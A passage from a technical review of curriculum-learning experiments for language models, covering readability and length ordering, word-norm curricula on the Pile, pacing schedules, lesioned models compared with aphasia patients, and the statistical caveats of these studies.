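| Topicalisation | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The model had partly learned a shared mechanism, but each direction worked best on the construction it came from. Desai and Nair expected better transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but found the reverse. The average difference over training was small and disappeared when the model trained for longer.

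This resembles the result in patients, but it is a different kind of transfer, because the model had seen both constructions in ordinary text and the experiment did not change the training order. Topicalisation is also rarer than a wh-question but not more complex in the relevant sense, since neither example has an embedded clause. The more useful finding for a curriculum is that the mechanism develops slowly, so an experiment that stops after 10 million tokens may end before there is much to transfer.

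Desai and Nair also describe an earlier study that comes closer to testing the complexity account. In 2024, Katherine Howitt, Nair and two co-workers gave LSTM networks extra clefts or topicalised sentences in their training data. This did not improve the networks' handling of other filler-gap constructions, including wh-questions. The networks also learned from ordinary text, so the result does not show what would happen if clefts came first, but it does not support the idea that complex examples automatically help with simpler ones.

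### Comparing patients with damaged models

A clinical hierarchy for people with aphasia is more likely to suit a language model if the same things are difficult for both the people and the model. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared 88 people with aphasia to a model that names pictures. They damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights and gave it the same 175 pictures as the patients.

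They sorted the answers into eight categories, one for correct answers and seven for kinds of error. In six categories, the pictures that produced that kind of answer in patients tended to produce it in the model too, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. For correct answers, the correlation was 0.50 with the damaged model but only 0.13 with the undamaged one.

The two exceptions were real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to it. Yang and co-workers had predicted these mismatches because the model has no system for assembling the sounds of words. Invented words that sound like the target are harder to explain this way, because the patients and the model did match on those.

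These results concern the difficulty of individual words, so they provide no support for ranking sentences by grammar. The study also found no significant link between patients' improvement over time and a decrease in the noise level that best matched their errors. Damaging a model this way may imitate some effects of aphasia but not recovery from it.

Retraining a damaged model resembles therapy more closely. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used a language model made of many specialised parts called experts. They erased the learning of the experts most important for grammar or meaning, froze them, and retrained the rest on everyday conversations. The model recovered a significant part of its ability. Several of the same researchers gave damaged models a text version of a standard aphasia test in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically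 Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026). Damage to parts linked with a particular type of aphasia caused more systematic, aphasia-like declines than random damage of the same size.

The 2025 experiment varied how much conversation the model received, from 20% to 100% of the collection, but did not order it by complexity. The three-stage curriculum could provide such an order. If starting with object relatives worked best for damaged models but not for untrained ones, the patients' earlier knowledge of grammar would be a likely reason for the clinical result.

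## Readability ordering tested on Italian Wikipedia

Dini and colleagues, including Brunato, sorted ten million sentences from Italian Wikipedia by readability or length. They trained 96 language models, 60 of them on randomly ordered sentences to measure how much the results vary by chance. Sorting changed the course of training a good deal but made little difference to the finished models' performance.

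### Earlier studies of readability ordering

The first studies had reported clearer benefits. Agrawal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Corpus Ordering in Language Modeling*, trained BERT on WikiText-103, the larger of the two Wikipedia collections that Campos used. They scored each article by Flesch Reading Ease, divided the articles into three groups of roughly equal size, and trained on one group after another. The table gives the average score on eight GLUE tasks:

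| Order | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Easiest articles first | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| Hardest articles first | 63.9 | 63.8 |

After one pass, the reversed curriculum had the highest score. Training in random order took two passes, or 56,400 steps, to come close to the score the reversed curriculum reached in 32,100 steps. Agrawal and colleagues therefore conclude that ordering can nearly halve the amount of training.

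The second column makes this less convincing. The reversed curriculum's lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4, and the easy-first model scored two points lower with twice as much training. Most of that drop comes from one question-answer matching task, where accuracy fell from 62.1% to 50.5%, the level of guessing. One such failure changes the average by about as much as the choice of curriculum did, and Agrawal and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also ordered articles by type-token ratio, from high to low. The resulting model had a lower perplexity than the random baseline (389 against 441) but a much lower GLUE score (57.4), again because it did no better than guessing on some tasks.

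Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2023), in *Modeling Easiness for Training Transformers with Curriculum Learning*, combined readability with sentence length and word rarity. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1, added the three together and sorted the much smaller WikiText-2. They also cut the text into blocks that grew from 64 to 512 tokens during training, a method from earlier work by Koichi Nagatsuka and co-workers. Averaging their eight GLUE scores gives:

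| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, blocks of 512 tokens | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| Growing blocks only | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Growing blocks, sorted by readability | 69.0 | 68.1 |
| Growing blocks, sorted by length and rarity | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Growing blocks, sorted by all three | 72.6 | 70.6 |

More than half of the improvement comes from the growing blocks, which fits Edman and Bylinina's finding that short inputs help regardless of order. Sorting by readability alone did slightly worse than not sorting, and adding readability to the other two measures raised the average by only 0.3 points. The gain from combining length and rarity is hard to explain, because each alone gave BERT about the same score as growing blocks without sorting. The two measures also overlap a great deal, since the rarity score is a sum over the words in a sentence and so rises with length.

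In *Are All Languages Equal?*, Pucci, Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023) applied the same method to Italian and French translations of WikiText-2. On the Italian text, the method lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 135 to 117, but the reported loss rose from 6.24 to 6.43. Perplexity and loss should rise or fall together on the same text, so these figures are weak evidence that the method works in Italian.

### The Italian experiment

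Dini and colleagues used sentences of 6 to 60 tokens, about 240 million tokens in all. They trained an encoder like BERT and a decoder like GPT-2, each with about 65 million parameters, for three epochs with 256 sentences per batch. They sorted all the sentences by length, by Gulpease (which combines sentence and word length) or by Read-IT (which also considers vocabulary and syntax), and kept the same order in every epoch. They ran each order forwards and backwards with three seeds.

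For the baselines, they shuffled the corpus five times and also used each shuffle in reverse. A reversed shuffle is another random order, so this gave ten random orders with three seeds each, or 30 models of each type.

The data was almost the same in every run. Dini and colleagues dropped about 4% of the sentences from the Gulpease and Read-IT runs because those sentences had no valid score.

Each sentence was a separate training example, so no model saw a sentence together with its neighbours. This allows exact control over the order, but it means the random baselines also lack context. The experiment therefore can't show how much a model loses when sorting breaks up connected text, a problem Kriš and Šuppa tried to avoid by scoring whole documents. The training text also comes from one source in one language, and its easiest sentences are short encyclopaedia entries, which have little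 in common with speech to toddlers.

### Shorter training times

Sorting by length cut the encoder's training time from 7 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 18 minutes, and the decoder's from 6 hours 21 minutes to 4 hours 27 minutes. This saving of nearly 30% comes from processing less padding, not from any change in learning. Software processes a batch as a rectangular grid, so it fills out shorter sentences with dummy tokens, called padding, to match the longest one. A shuffled batch of 256 sentences nearly always includes some long ones, so the computer spends much of its time on padding. Sentences of about the same length need almost no padding when batched together.

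The other measures saved less time because they depend less on length. Gulpease cut the encoder's training time by about 23% and Read-IT by 5–9%. The shortest-first and longest-first orders took exactly the same time, so putting the easy sentences first does not affect training time. An experimenter could get most of the saving without a curriculum by batching sentences of similar length and then shuffling the batches.

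### Loss and epoch boundaries

The training loss fell faster at first with the easy-first orders than with random order, but the advantage reversed after about 15% of training. In a three-epoch run, this is shortly before the middle of the first epoch, roughly where the sorted sentences go from easier than average to harder than average. The early lead therefore probably reflects easier text more than faster learning. Dini and colleagues point out that this loss comes from the training sentences and doesn't measure generalisation.

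A full sort also causes an abrupt change whenever an epoch ends. When the shortest sentences come first, the model goes from sentences of about 60 tokens straight back to ones of six. The encoder's loss jumped at each boundary, in both the forward and the reversed orders. It also rose slightly just before each epoch ended. Dini and colleagues suspect that unusual sentences collect at both ends of the ranking. The most complex ones include leftover pieces of tables, and the shortest ones give an encoder little context for predicting a hidden word.

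The decoder's loss followed the difficulty of the text more directly. In the forward orders, it dropped at the start of each epoch and then gradually rose, and in the reversed orders it did the opposite.

These jumps come from the schedule and would not occur in a single pass, or if the corpus were shuffled after the first epoch. *Beyond Random Sampling* reports lasting gains from a sorted warm-up followed by random order, and lists Flesch Reading Ease among its best measures. Dini and colleagues did not test a phased schedule or a growing pool, so some orders may have done poorly because of the full sort, which makes neighbouring batches as similar as possible.

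### Perplexity on new sentences

To test generalisation, Dini and colleagues measured perplexity on 1,000 new Wikipedia sentences and 1,000 sentences from a collection of mostly newspaper text. No sorted order had a clear advantage. Sorting by Read-IT, in either direction, came closest to random order, with slightly higher perplexity and about the same speed of learning. Sorting by Gulpease caused sharp increases in perplexity at the epoch boundaries in both types of model, and sorting by length did so mainly in the encoder.

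They also compared which sentences were difficult for the models. For each pair of models, they ranked the test sentences by perplexity and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. Models trained in different random orders produced very similar rankings. Decoders trained in the forward orders also ranked the sentences much like those trained in random order, with correlations above 0.93, and only the reversed orders gave noticeably different rankings. Training order affected the encoders more. Apart from those trained with Read-IT, most of the sorted encoders ranked the sentences quite differently from the random baselines, and the shortest-first and longest-first encoders were among the pairs with the lowest correlations.

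Part of this may be a recency effect. Training ended at the end of an epoch, so the shortest-first models had just trained on very long sentences and the longest-first models on very short ones. Testing halfway through an epoch might have shown smaller differences.

Recency could also explain an earlier result from Pisa. *L'impatto dell'ordinamento dei dati nei Large Language Models* (2024), a master's thesis that Dini co-supervised, compared nine BERT models trained on Wikipedia sentences in forward, reversed and random orders. The models trained from easy to hard predicted long or complex sentences better than those trained in random order, and the thesis concludes that a curriculum can improve generalisation. But these models had also seen the hardest sentences last. The comparison was also small, with an average of fewer than two models for each of the five orders (two measures in two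 directions, plus random). The larger study did not confirm a general benefit.

### Probing for linguistic features

Dini and colleagues used probing to find out what the models had learned about grammar. They froze each model, averaged its internal activations over the words of a sentence, and trained a simple regression to predict a property of the sentence from that average. If the regression succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property. Dini and colleagues tested 60 properties, including the number of words, the proportion of pronouns, verb tense and the length of the longest dependency link. They trained the regressions on 8,000 sentences and scored them by the correlation between predicted and true values on another 2,000.

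Averaged over all 60 features, none of the sorted orders clearly beat random order at the end of training. Easy-to-hard Gulpease and both directions of Read-IT did about as well as random. Hard-to-easy Gulpease and longest-first order did worse in both types of model. Shortest-first order was the worst for the encoder but among the best for the decoder. Dini and colleagues suggest that short sentences make it easier for a decoder to start predicting the next word, while an encoder needs more varied syntax early on.

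Probing scores rose and fell within each epoch, and were generally higher while the model was training on complex sentences. The reversed orders ended on simple sentences, when their scores had just fallen, while most of the forward orders ended near a high point. Some of the gap between the two directions may therefore depend on when training stopped. The encoder trained on the shortest sentences first was an exception, as its scores fell towards the end of each epoch even though the sentences were getting longer.

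### An apparent head start

Early in training, the longest-first models seemed to learn many features sooner than the random baselines. To identify such cases, Dini and colleagues converted each probing score to

z = (score − mean of the random baselines) / standard deviation of the random baselines,

and counted a feature as supported only if z was above 2 for all three seeds. This is a strict criterion, so chance is unlikely to produce many supported features.

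But this compared models after the same number of training steps, not the same amount of text. The table shows how many million tokens each model had processed by the tenth checkpoint, after 4,000 steps and about a million sentences:

| Order | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Gulpease, easy first | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Read-IT, easy first | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| Random | 30.6 | 27.6 |
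| Read-IT, hard first | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| Gulpease, hard first | 47.1 | 43.9 |
| Longest first | 60.0 | 55.9 |

By this point, the longest-first encoder had been trained on almost twice as much text as the random baseline and about seven times as much as the shortest-first encoder. When Dini and colleagues compared models after the same number of tokens, the features that had seemed to develop earlier under longest-first order no longer did.

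The same problem can make an easy-first curriculum look worse than it is. After 4,000 steps, the shortest-first encoder had been trained on less than a third as much text as the random baseline, so it would probably have scored lower even if order had no effect.

One early result doesn't fit this explanation. Read-IT from easy to hard was the second most effective order for the encoder in this phase, although that encoder had been trained on only 17.9 million tokens. The encoder did better than the random baselines on a few features, such as the proportion of explicit subjects and of clauses that modify a noun. Italian often leaves out the subject, so a model has to learn when one is present. The effect did not appear in the decoder.

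### Late gains on the features used for sorting

By the end of training, every model had made three passes through nearly the same text, so differences in exposure can no longer explain much. Most of the features that still improved were closely related to the measure used for sorting:

| Sorted by | Features with a consistent late gain |
|---|---|
| Gulpease, either direction | Average word length, in both types of model |
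| Length, shortest first | Number of words and longest dependency link, in both types of model |
| Length, longest first | Number of words, in the encoder |
| Read-IT, easy first | Proportion of pronouns, in the decoder |

The largest gain was for average word length, where the Gulpease models scored about 0.1 higher than all the others. Word length is one of the two quantities in the Gulpease formula. None of the measures includes the longest dependency link, but long sentences tend to have longer links.

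This is the clearest evidence in the study that order can have a lasting effect on a model, since it appears in all three seeds and often in both architectures. It doesn't support training from easy to hard, though. Ordering by Gulpease improved the encoding of word length whether the sentences ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy, so the important factor seems to be that sentences with similar values appeared together. Dini and colleagues conclude that ordering biases a model towards certain properties and that an experimenter should choose a measure with a specific goal in mind.

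It is less clear how useful such a bias is. Word length is easy to measure directly, and a model that represents it more accurately does not necessarily know more grammar. Read-IT accounts for grammatical structure, so it might have been expected to help with features such as subordinate clauses, but its only consistent late gain was for pronouns. Its score combines many properties, which may be why sorting by it doesn't emphasise any of them strongly. The study didn't test the models on minimal pairs, so it is unknown whether any of the orders changed their grammatical judgements.

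### The shape of the representation space

A model represents each sentence as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Dini and colleagues measured how the points for 10,000 sentences were distributed in this space, in three ways:

- IsoScore runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the points spread out evenly in all directions.
- PCA@99 is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance.
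- TwoNN estimates the number of dimensions locally, from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours.

In the encoder, sorting by length or Gulpease, in ascending or descending order, lowered the first two measures. The points then varied mostly along a few dominant directions, whereas they spread more evenly with Read-IT and random order. In the decoder, IsoScore ended at similar values for all orders but changed sharply at the epoch boundaries when texts were sorted by length or Gulpease. The number of directions hardly differed between orders.

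Dini and colleagues think this happens because neighbouring batches are similar. If hundreds of batches in a row contain sentences of the same length, their gradients point in similar directions and keep strengthening the same few patterns. Read-IT combines several properties, so sentences with the same score can look different, which would explain why Read-IT order resembled random order in many of the tests.

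TwoNN ended at nearly the same value for every order, so sorting changed the overall shape of the space but had little effect on how each sentence relates to its closest neighbours. This may be one reason the visible changes inside the models made so little difference to their performance.

### Performance after fine-tuning

Dini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three tasks. One was to label the word class of each word. Another was to predict how complex people find a sentence, based on ratings from 1 to 7 by 20 people. The last was to recognise positive and negative sentiment in tweets. The table shows the correlation with the human ratings for complexity and F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the other two. Each score is an average over three seeds, and the last row gives the lowest and highest of the ten random orders:

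| Order | Complexity, encoder | Complexity, decoder | Word classes, encoder | Word classes, decoder | Sentiment, encoder | Sentiment, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 0.819 | 0.833 | 0.963 | 0.910 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Longest first | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.739 | 0.727 |
| Gulpease, easy first | 0.835 | 0.838 | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Gulpease, hard first | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.964 | 0.911 | 0.755 | 0.742 |
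| Read-IT, easy first | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.965 | 0.916 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| Read-IT, hard first | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.962 | 0.913 | 0.740 | 0.730 |
| Random | 0.827–0.838 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.964–0.967 | 0.911–0.916 | 0.740–0.748 | 0.709–0.730 |

Most of the sorted orders are within about 0.01 of the random average, and many fall inside the range of the random orders. Without the ten random orders, some of these differences would have been easy to mistake for effects of the curriculum. Two of the random orders differ from each other by 0.021 on sentiment in the decoder.

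On word classes, some sorted models improved slightly faster at first, even when compared at equal token counts. This advantage was gone after roughly 200 million tokens, before the end of the first epoch. The two length orders finished just below the range of the randomly ordered models in both types of model.

Sorting gave the decoders a small but more lasting benefit in predicting complexity. All six sorted orders ended with a smaller average error than the random orders did on average, by at most 0.01 on the seven-point scale. Dini and colleagues suggest that sorting by difficulty suits a task about difficulty. The reversed orders again did about as well as the forward ones.

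The largest positive exception is the reversed Gulpease order on sentiment. It scored 0.755 with the encoder and 0.742 with the decoder, higher than any of the random orders. Pretraining improved sentiment scores by only about 0.04, so a gain of 0.01 to 0.02 is substantial. Chance is a less likely explanation because both architectures showed the gain, but the scores fluctuated during training, and one or two unusual results are to be expected in a table of this size.

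It is not obvious why the reversed Gulpease order should help with sentiment. It ends with short, simple sentences, which may have better prepared the model for short texts like tweets, but longest-first order also ends with short sentences and scored 0.739 and 0.727, no better than random order.

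## Word norms and lexical diversity at billions of tokens

The Italian models trained on a few hundred million tokens from a single source. Large language models train on trillions of tokens from many sources, including web pages, books and computer code. A curriculum for them no longer has to make up for a shortage of text, but it could still save computing time or improve the final model. Three recent projects tested this with word norms or measures of lexical diversity.

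### Accuracy from 14 million to 1 billion parameters

Elgaar and Amiri used Pythia, a family of GPT-type models with a published training recipe, and the Pile, a large public mixture of text. They cut the Pile into sequences of 2,048 tokens, joining short documents and splitting long ones. They then sorted the sequences by average age of acquisition, average word frequency or verb variation, and trained each model on 300 billion tokens. At 1 billion parameters, where one run took 5,700 GPU-hours, they compared only verb variation with random order.

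They tested the finished models on eight tasks, mostly science questions, common sense and reading. The highest average score came from ordering the data by word frequency at 14 million parameters, by verb variation at 31 and 70 million, by age of acquisition at 160 million, and from random order at 410 million and 1 billion.

One small pronoun test, WSC, distorts these averages. In nine of the 22 runs the score was exactly 36.5%, which suggests that those models gave the same answer to every question. At 410 million parameters, all three curricula scored 36.5% and random order scored 60.6%, which accounts for nearly all of its three-point lead. The table therefore gives the average of the other seven tasks, in percent:

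| Parameters | Age of acquisition | Word frequency | Verb variation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 34.1 | 34.1 | 34.2 | 32.1 |
| 31 million | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 35.1 |
| 70 million | 40.0 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 39.4 |
| 160 million | 45.4 | 45.7 | 44.8 | 43.0 |
| 410 million | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| 1 billion | – | – | 52.0 | 52.5 |

Every curriculum beat random order by 0.1 to 2.7 points in models with up to 160 million parameters. The advantage disappeared at the two larger sizes. A second round of tests, with five worked examples in each prompt, gave similar results.

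In the smallest models, most of the gain comes from SciQ, a set of science questions, and LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage. At 14 million parameters, ordering the data by verb variation raised the SciQ score from 41.8% to 51.8% and the LAMBADA score from 5.9% to 11.1%, while the combined score on the other five tasks fell slightly.

Elgaar and Amiri report one score for each order and size. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports on Pythia runs with ten seeds at each of five sizes and describes training as largely stable, with some exceptions. A ten-point gain on SciQ is therefore probably real, but a half-point gap between two curricula could easily be due to chance.

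### Sorting a mixed corpus also sorts its sources

Elgaar and Amiri checked whether their measures reflect what is hard for a model by correlating each sequence's score with the models' average loss on it. The correlation, averaged over the five smaller model sizes, was 0.764 for verb variation, 0.730 for word frequency and 0.616 for age of acquisition.

The frequency curriculum started with rare words because the loss was, counterintuitively, higher on passages with common ones. Bengio and colleagues had started with common words, so the two experiments test different ideas even though both order text by frequency.

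The composition of the Pile probably explains this. Computer code, web addresses and tables of numbers contain few words from the English word lists, and the software finds few verbs in them, so they tend to score low on all three measures. Much of this material is also easy to predict, since a closing bracket is easier to guess than the next word of a novel. A corpus could be half code, with a loss near 1 and a score near 0, and half prose, with a loss near 3 and a high score. The correlation between score and loss would then be close to 1 even if the two were unrelated within each half.

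Elgaar and Amiri looked at samples from each ordering to see what kind of text it put where:

| Order | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | Conversation and instructions, but also code and tables | Formal prose, documentation | Academic and technical vocabulary, lists of advertising keywords |
| Word frequency | Code, web addresses, foreign-language text, dense technical writing | Stories, conversation, academic prose | Repetitive strings, such as a long row of the letter "A" |
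| Verb variation | Markup, lists, code | Expository prose | Text with the most varied verbs |

Sorting by a word norm therefore also sorted the corpus by source, and it ranked some documents oddly. In the age-of-acquisition order, a forum post asking whether it is all right to buy cat food came three quarters of the way through. A string of search terms about life insurance came at the very end, where the most advanced English should be.

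An experimenter could separate the two effects by sorting the text within each source and keeping the source proportions constant throughout training. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) uses a simpler method on a BabyLM-sized corpus, testing ordering by source and ordering by lexical diversity as separate curricula.

The same problem affects the study's most interesting control, in which Elgaar and Amiri ordered the data from high to low verb variation. This reversed curriculum lost much of the accuracy advantage, so direction clearly mattered, unlike in the Italian experiment, where forward and reversed orders often did equally well. But the reversed order ended with markup, lists and code, and the tests are in ordinary English. A model that has just trained on code is at a disadvantage in such tests, whatever it learned about verbs earlier.

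### Gradient noise and the output head

Elgaar and Amiri attribute the gains in small models to more stable training. They cite two measurements to argue that random order makes training noisier and damages the model's last layer late in training.

The gradient noise scale compares the disagreement between examples with the direction they have in common. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) estimates it from gradients at two batch sizes. If G is the gradient over all the data and S is the total variance of single-example gradients, the expected squared length of the gradient from a batch of B examples is

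E|G_B|² = |G|² + S/B,

and the noise scale is S/|G|². Say the squared length averages 5 for batches of 32 sequences and 2 for batches of 128. Then S = 128 and |G|² = 1, so the noise scale is 128. At that batch size, signal and noise are equally strong.

For models with 14 to 70 million parameters, random order often gave a higher noise scale than the curricula, especially later in training. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

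Less gradient noise is not necessarily an advantage, though. In a sorted corpus, gradients are more alike because neighbouring sequences are similar, and following them may improve the model only on the current kind of text.

The second measurement concerns the output head, the layer that turns the model's summary of the context into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The summary has d dimensions, and a small d limits which combinations of probabilities the head can produce. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Why do small language models underperform?* that predictions became noticeably worse when the head had fewer than about 1,000 independent dimensions, even if the rest of the model was large. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has 768 dimensions and the 410-million-parameter model has 1,024, so this threshold falls close to the model size at which the benefit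 of the curricula disappeared.

Small models can also get worse late in training, which Godey and colleagues call saturation. It coincides with a sudden change in the head, in which a few directions come to dominate the others. Elgaar and Amiri tracked this with the singular entropy,

H = Σ pᵢ log(r pᵢ),

where r is the number of directions and pᵢ is the share of direction i in their total strength. H is 0 if all directions are equally strong and log r if a single one has all the strength. In models of up to 160 million parameters, H rose sharply late in training with random order and stayed lower with the curricula. At 410 million, the orders hardly differed.

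If curricula help by preventing late damage, stopping earlier might help as much. Godey and colleagues tested the best and the final checkpoint of the published 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which trained in random order. Three of their tasks also appear in Elgaar and Amiri's results (accuracy in percent):

| Model with 160 million parameters | LAMBADA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, best checkpoint | 40.3 | 79.6 | 46.5 |
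| Published model, final checkpoint | 38.0 | 73.4 | 43.2 |
| Elgaar and Amiri, random order | 32.9 | 73.7 | 43.9 |
| Elgaar and Amiri, age of acquisition | 38.3 | 77.4 | 44.9 |
| Elgaar and Amiri, word frequency | 40.9 | 77.3 | 47.2 |
| Elgaar and Amiri, verb variation | 38.2 | 76.4 | 46.1 |

The curriculum models finished at about the level the published model had reached before it declined, so keeping the best checkpoint of an ordinary run might give much of the same benefit. The comparison is rough because even the two randomly ordered models differ by five points on LAMBADA at the end of training.

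Elgaar and Amiri also offer a proof that lower noise keeps training stable. It assumes a strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. With a constant learning rate η, curvature of at least μ and gradient noise of at most σ², the expected squared distance from the best weights eventually falls to about ησ²/μ or less. If, as they assume, hard examples produce noisier gradients, a curriculum that postpones them keeps the weights closer to the best weights at first.

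The loss of a neural network has no such simple shape. The guarantee also covers only early training, when the model sees mostly easy text, but the measured benefits appeared late, when the model was training on the hardest text in the sorted corpus.

Elgaar and Amiri also examined whether curricula change the stages a model goes through. They took 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint of the 14-million-parameter models and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of a few states. This identified five states. Models trained in all four orders passed through the same states but spent different amounts of time in each. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that curricula do not create new phases of training. Fitting all the orders together somewhat biases the analysis toward this conclusion, although a phase peculiar to one order could still have appeared as a separate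 state.

### Large gains and losses on a few grammar tests

On BLiMP, the differences were concentrated in a few of the 67 sets. The table shows how many percentage points a curriculum scored above or below random order:

| BLiMP set | Curriculum | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-questions with a missing object | Verb variation | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
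| Causative verbs ("break the glass") | Verb variation | +8.0 | +2.1 | +6.4 | +2.2 | +3.5 |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | Verb variation | −30.5 | −15.7 | −4.0 | −17.7 | +1.0 |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | Word frequency | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 |

Elgaar and Amiri emphasise the average gain of 9 points from verb variation on wh-questions (filler-gap dependencies) and the average loss of 14 points from word frequency on quantifiers. In their figures, verb variation lost almost as much on quantifiers, about 13 points on average. They picked out these sets because the differences were large, so some of the differences may not reappear in new runs. Of the four differences, only the gain on causatives has the same sign at every size.

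They suggest that the verb-variation curriculum helps with wh-questions because it exposes the model to varied verbs early. But the curriculum ran from low to high variation, so the model saw the sequences with the most varied verbs last. If verb variety explains the improvement, then this late exposure must have helped.

### Full sorting, pacing and interleaving

*Beyond Random Sampling* found that curricula helped models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the sizes at which Elgaar and Amiri's curricula had stopped helping. In the main experiments, Yang Zhang and co-workers trained a decoder with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of English web text at a fixed learning rate. They began with 15 measures and kept six that overlapped little: readability (Flesch Reading Ease), lexical diversity (MTLD), length in tokens, compression ratio (how far software can shrink the text), fertility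 (tokens per word) and perplexity under a simple language model. Only the readability formula is based directly on evidence about human readers. Scoring 10 billion tokens took less than half an hour per measure on one large machine, while training took about 84 GPU-hours.

Fully sorting the data by five of the six measures gave a higher average score across eight benchmarks than random order until about 4 billion tokens. After that the lead narrowed, and most runs ended at or slightly above the baseline. Sorting by MTLD gave a peak 1.8% above the baseline's peak and needed 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by length did about as well with 27.5% fewer steps.

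The readability model was the exception, starting below the baseline and improving steadily to the end. The sort order may explain why. According to the method description, the software sorts every score in ascending order, and a high Flesch score means easy text. If the sort used the raw score, this curriculum ran from hard to easy, and its success supports the reversed curriculum.

The next experiments used text from a much larger collection, divided into ten groups by difficulty. Linear pacing takes the same number of tokens from every group, in order. Quadratic pacing takes more from each successive group, in proportion to 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 121, so the last group supplies 24% of the training text and the first 0.8%. The model trained with readability ordering and quadratic pacing finished 1.6% above the baseline. Again assuming a raw sort, almost a quarter of that model's training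 text came from the easiest tenth of the collection, so its gain could come from which text was selected as much as from the order.

Interleaving runs through all ten groups in order ten times, with 1 billion tokens in each cycle. Under this schedule, only compression ratio and length kept a consistent advantage. MTLD did worse than random order during training, although it had been one of the best measures in a full sort. Its benefit seems to require one long progression.

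*Beyond Random Sampling*, presented at a conference in March 2026, claims in its abstract that curricula need 18–45% fewer steps to reach the baseline's performance. The 45% figure is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. The largest saving for matching the best score itself was 41.7%, with the interleaved compression-ratio curriculum. The savings also depend on which checkpoint scored best in each run, which is partly chance because benchmark averages fluctuate.

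Repeated runs make some of the gains more credible. Zhang and co-workers ran six of the settings and the baseline two more times, and the curricula stayed ahead on average, with little overlap between their range of results and the baseline's. But they chose these six because the first runs had gone well, and the averages include those first runs. The savings of 17.9% and 27.5% come from single runs, since the full sorts by MTLD and length were not among the six.

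The most lasting gains came from using a sorted corpus as a warm-up. The 0.5-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and the larger ones on 20 billion. Training then continued in random order, for 20 billion tokens with the largest model and 10 billion with the others:

| Warm-up order | Model size | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MTLD, full sort | 0.5 billion | 2.6–3.5% |
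| Length, full sort | 0.5 billion | 2.2% |
| Readability, quadratic pacing | 0.5 billion | 1.5% |
| Readability, quadratic pacing (longer warm-up) | 1 billion | 3.2% |
| MTLD, full sort (longer warm-up) | 1 billion | 2.1% |
| MTLD, full sort (longer warm-up) | 3 billion | 2.0% |

In another run, the 0.5-billion-parameter model with the MTLD warm-up was still about 3.1% ahead after 100 billion tokens.

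The amount of text per parameter may help reconcile these results with Elgaar and Amiri's. In the main experiments of *Beyond Random Sampling*, the model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and was still improving quickly, so a curriculum could speed it up. Elgaar and Amiri's 160-million-parameter model was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far into the range where small models deteriorate. The two studies may have measured different effects, an early gain in speed in the first and protection against late damage in the second. Elgaar and Amiri's 410-million-parameter model, with about 730 tokens per parameter, may have been trained too long to show the early gain, and may have been large enough to avoid most of the late damage. The studies also differ in their text, measures and schedules, and no experiment has varied only the number of tokens per parameter.

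### Lexical complexity in a 7-billion-parameter model

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with 7 billion parameters from two institutes in Beijing. Its developers cite work by Zhang and co-workers as a reason for using a curriculum in the first stage of pretraining, which covered 0.99 trillion tokens. They ordered general text from low to high lexical complexity and mixed in code and mathematics at fixed proportions, in random order. This avoids the main problem with sorting the Pile, which was that code collected at one end.

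The developers treated code and mathematics separately because the complexity score failed on both. Among 25,000 code documents, a program that builds a grid for a game world ranked as the third least complex, while two lines that load a data file ranked as the third most complex. Among the mathematical texts, a difficult puzzle about connecting cells with non-crossing lines ranked near the bottom, and a one-sentence statement that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) ranked near the top. The developers blame imports, boilerplate and other surface features. Length may also matter, since the shorter text in both pairs scored as more complex, and short texts have less room to repeat words.

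Before the full run, the developers compared two 7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with the same mixture of sources. They measured bits per byte, which is the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better:

| Test | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.03 | 1.12 |
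| ARC (science questions) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.05 | 1.08 |

The two models were tested on unmatched samples of code, and the developers say that the very large improvement there shows only the direction of the effect. On mathematics, where the samples matched, the gain was 0.03.

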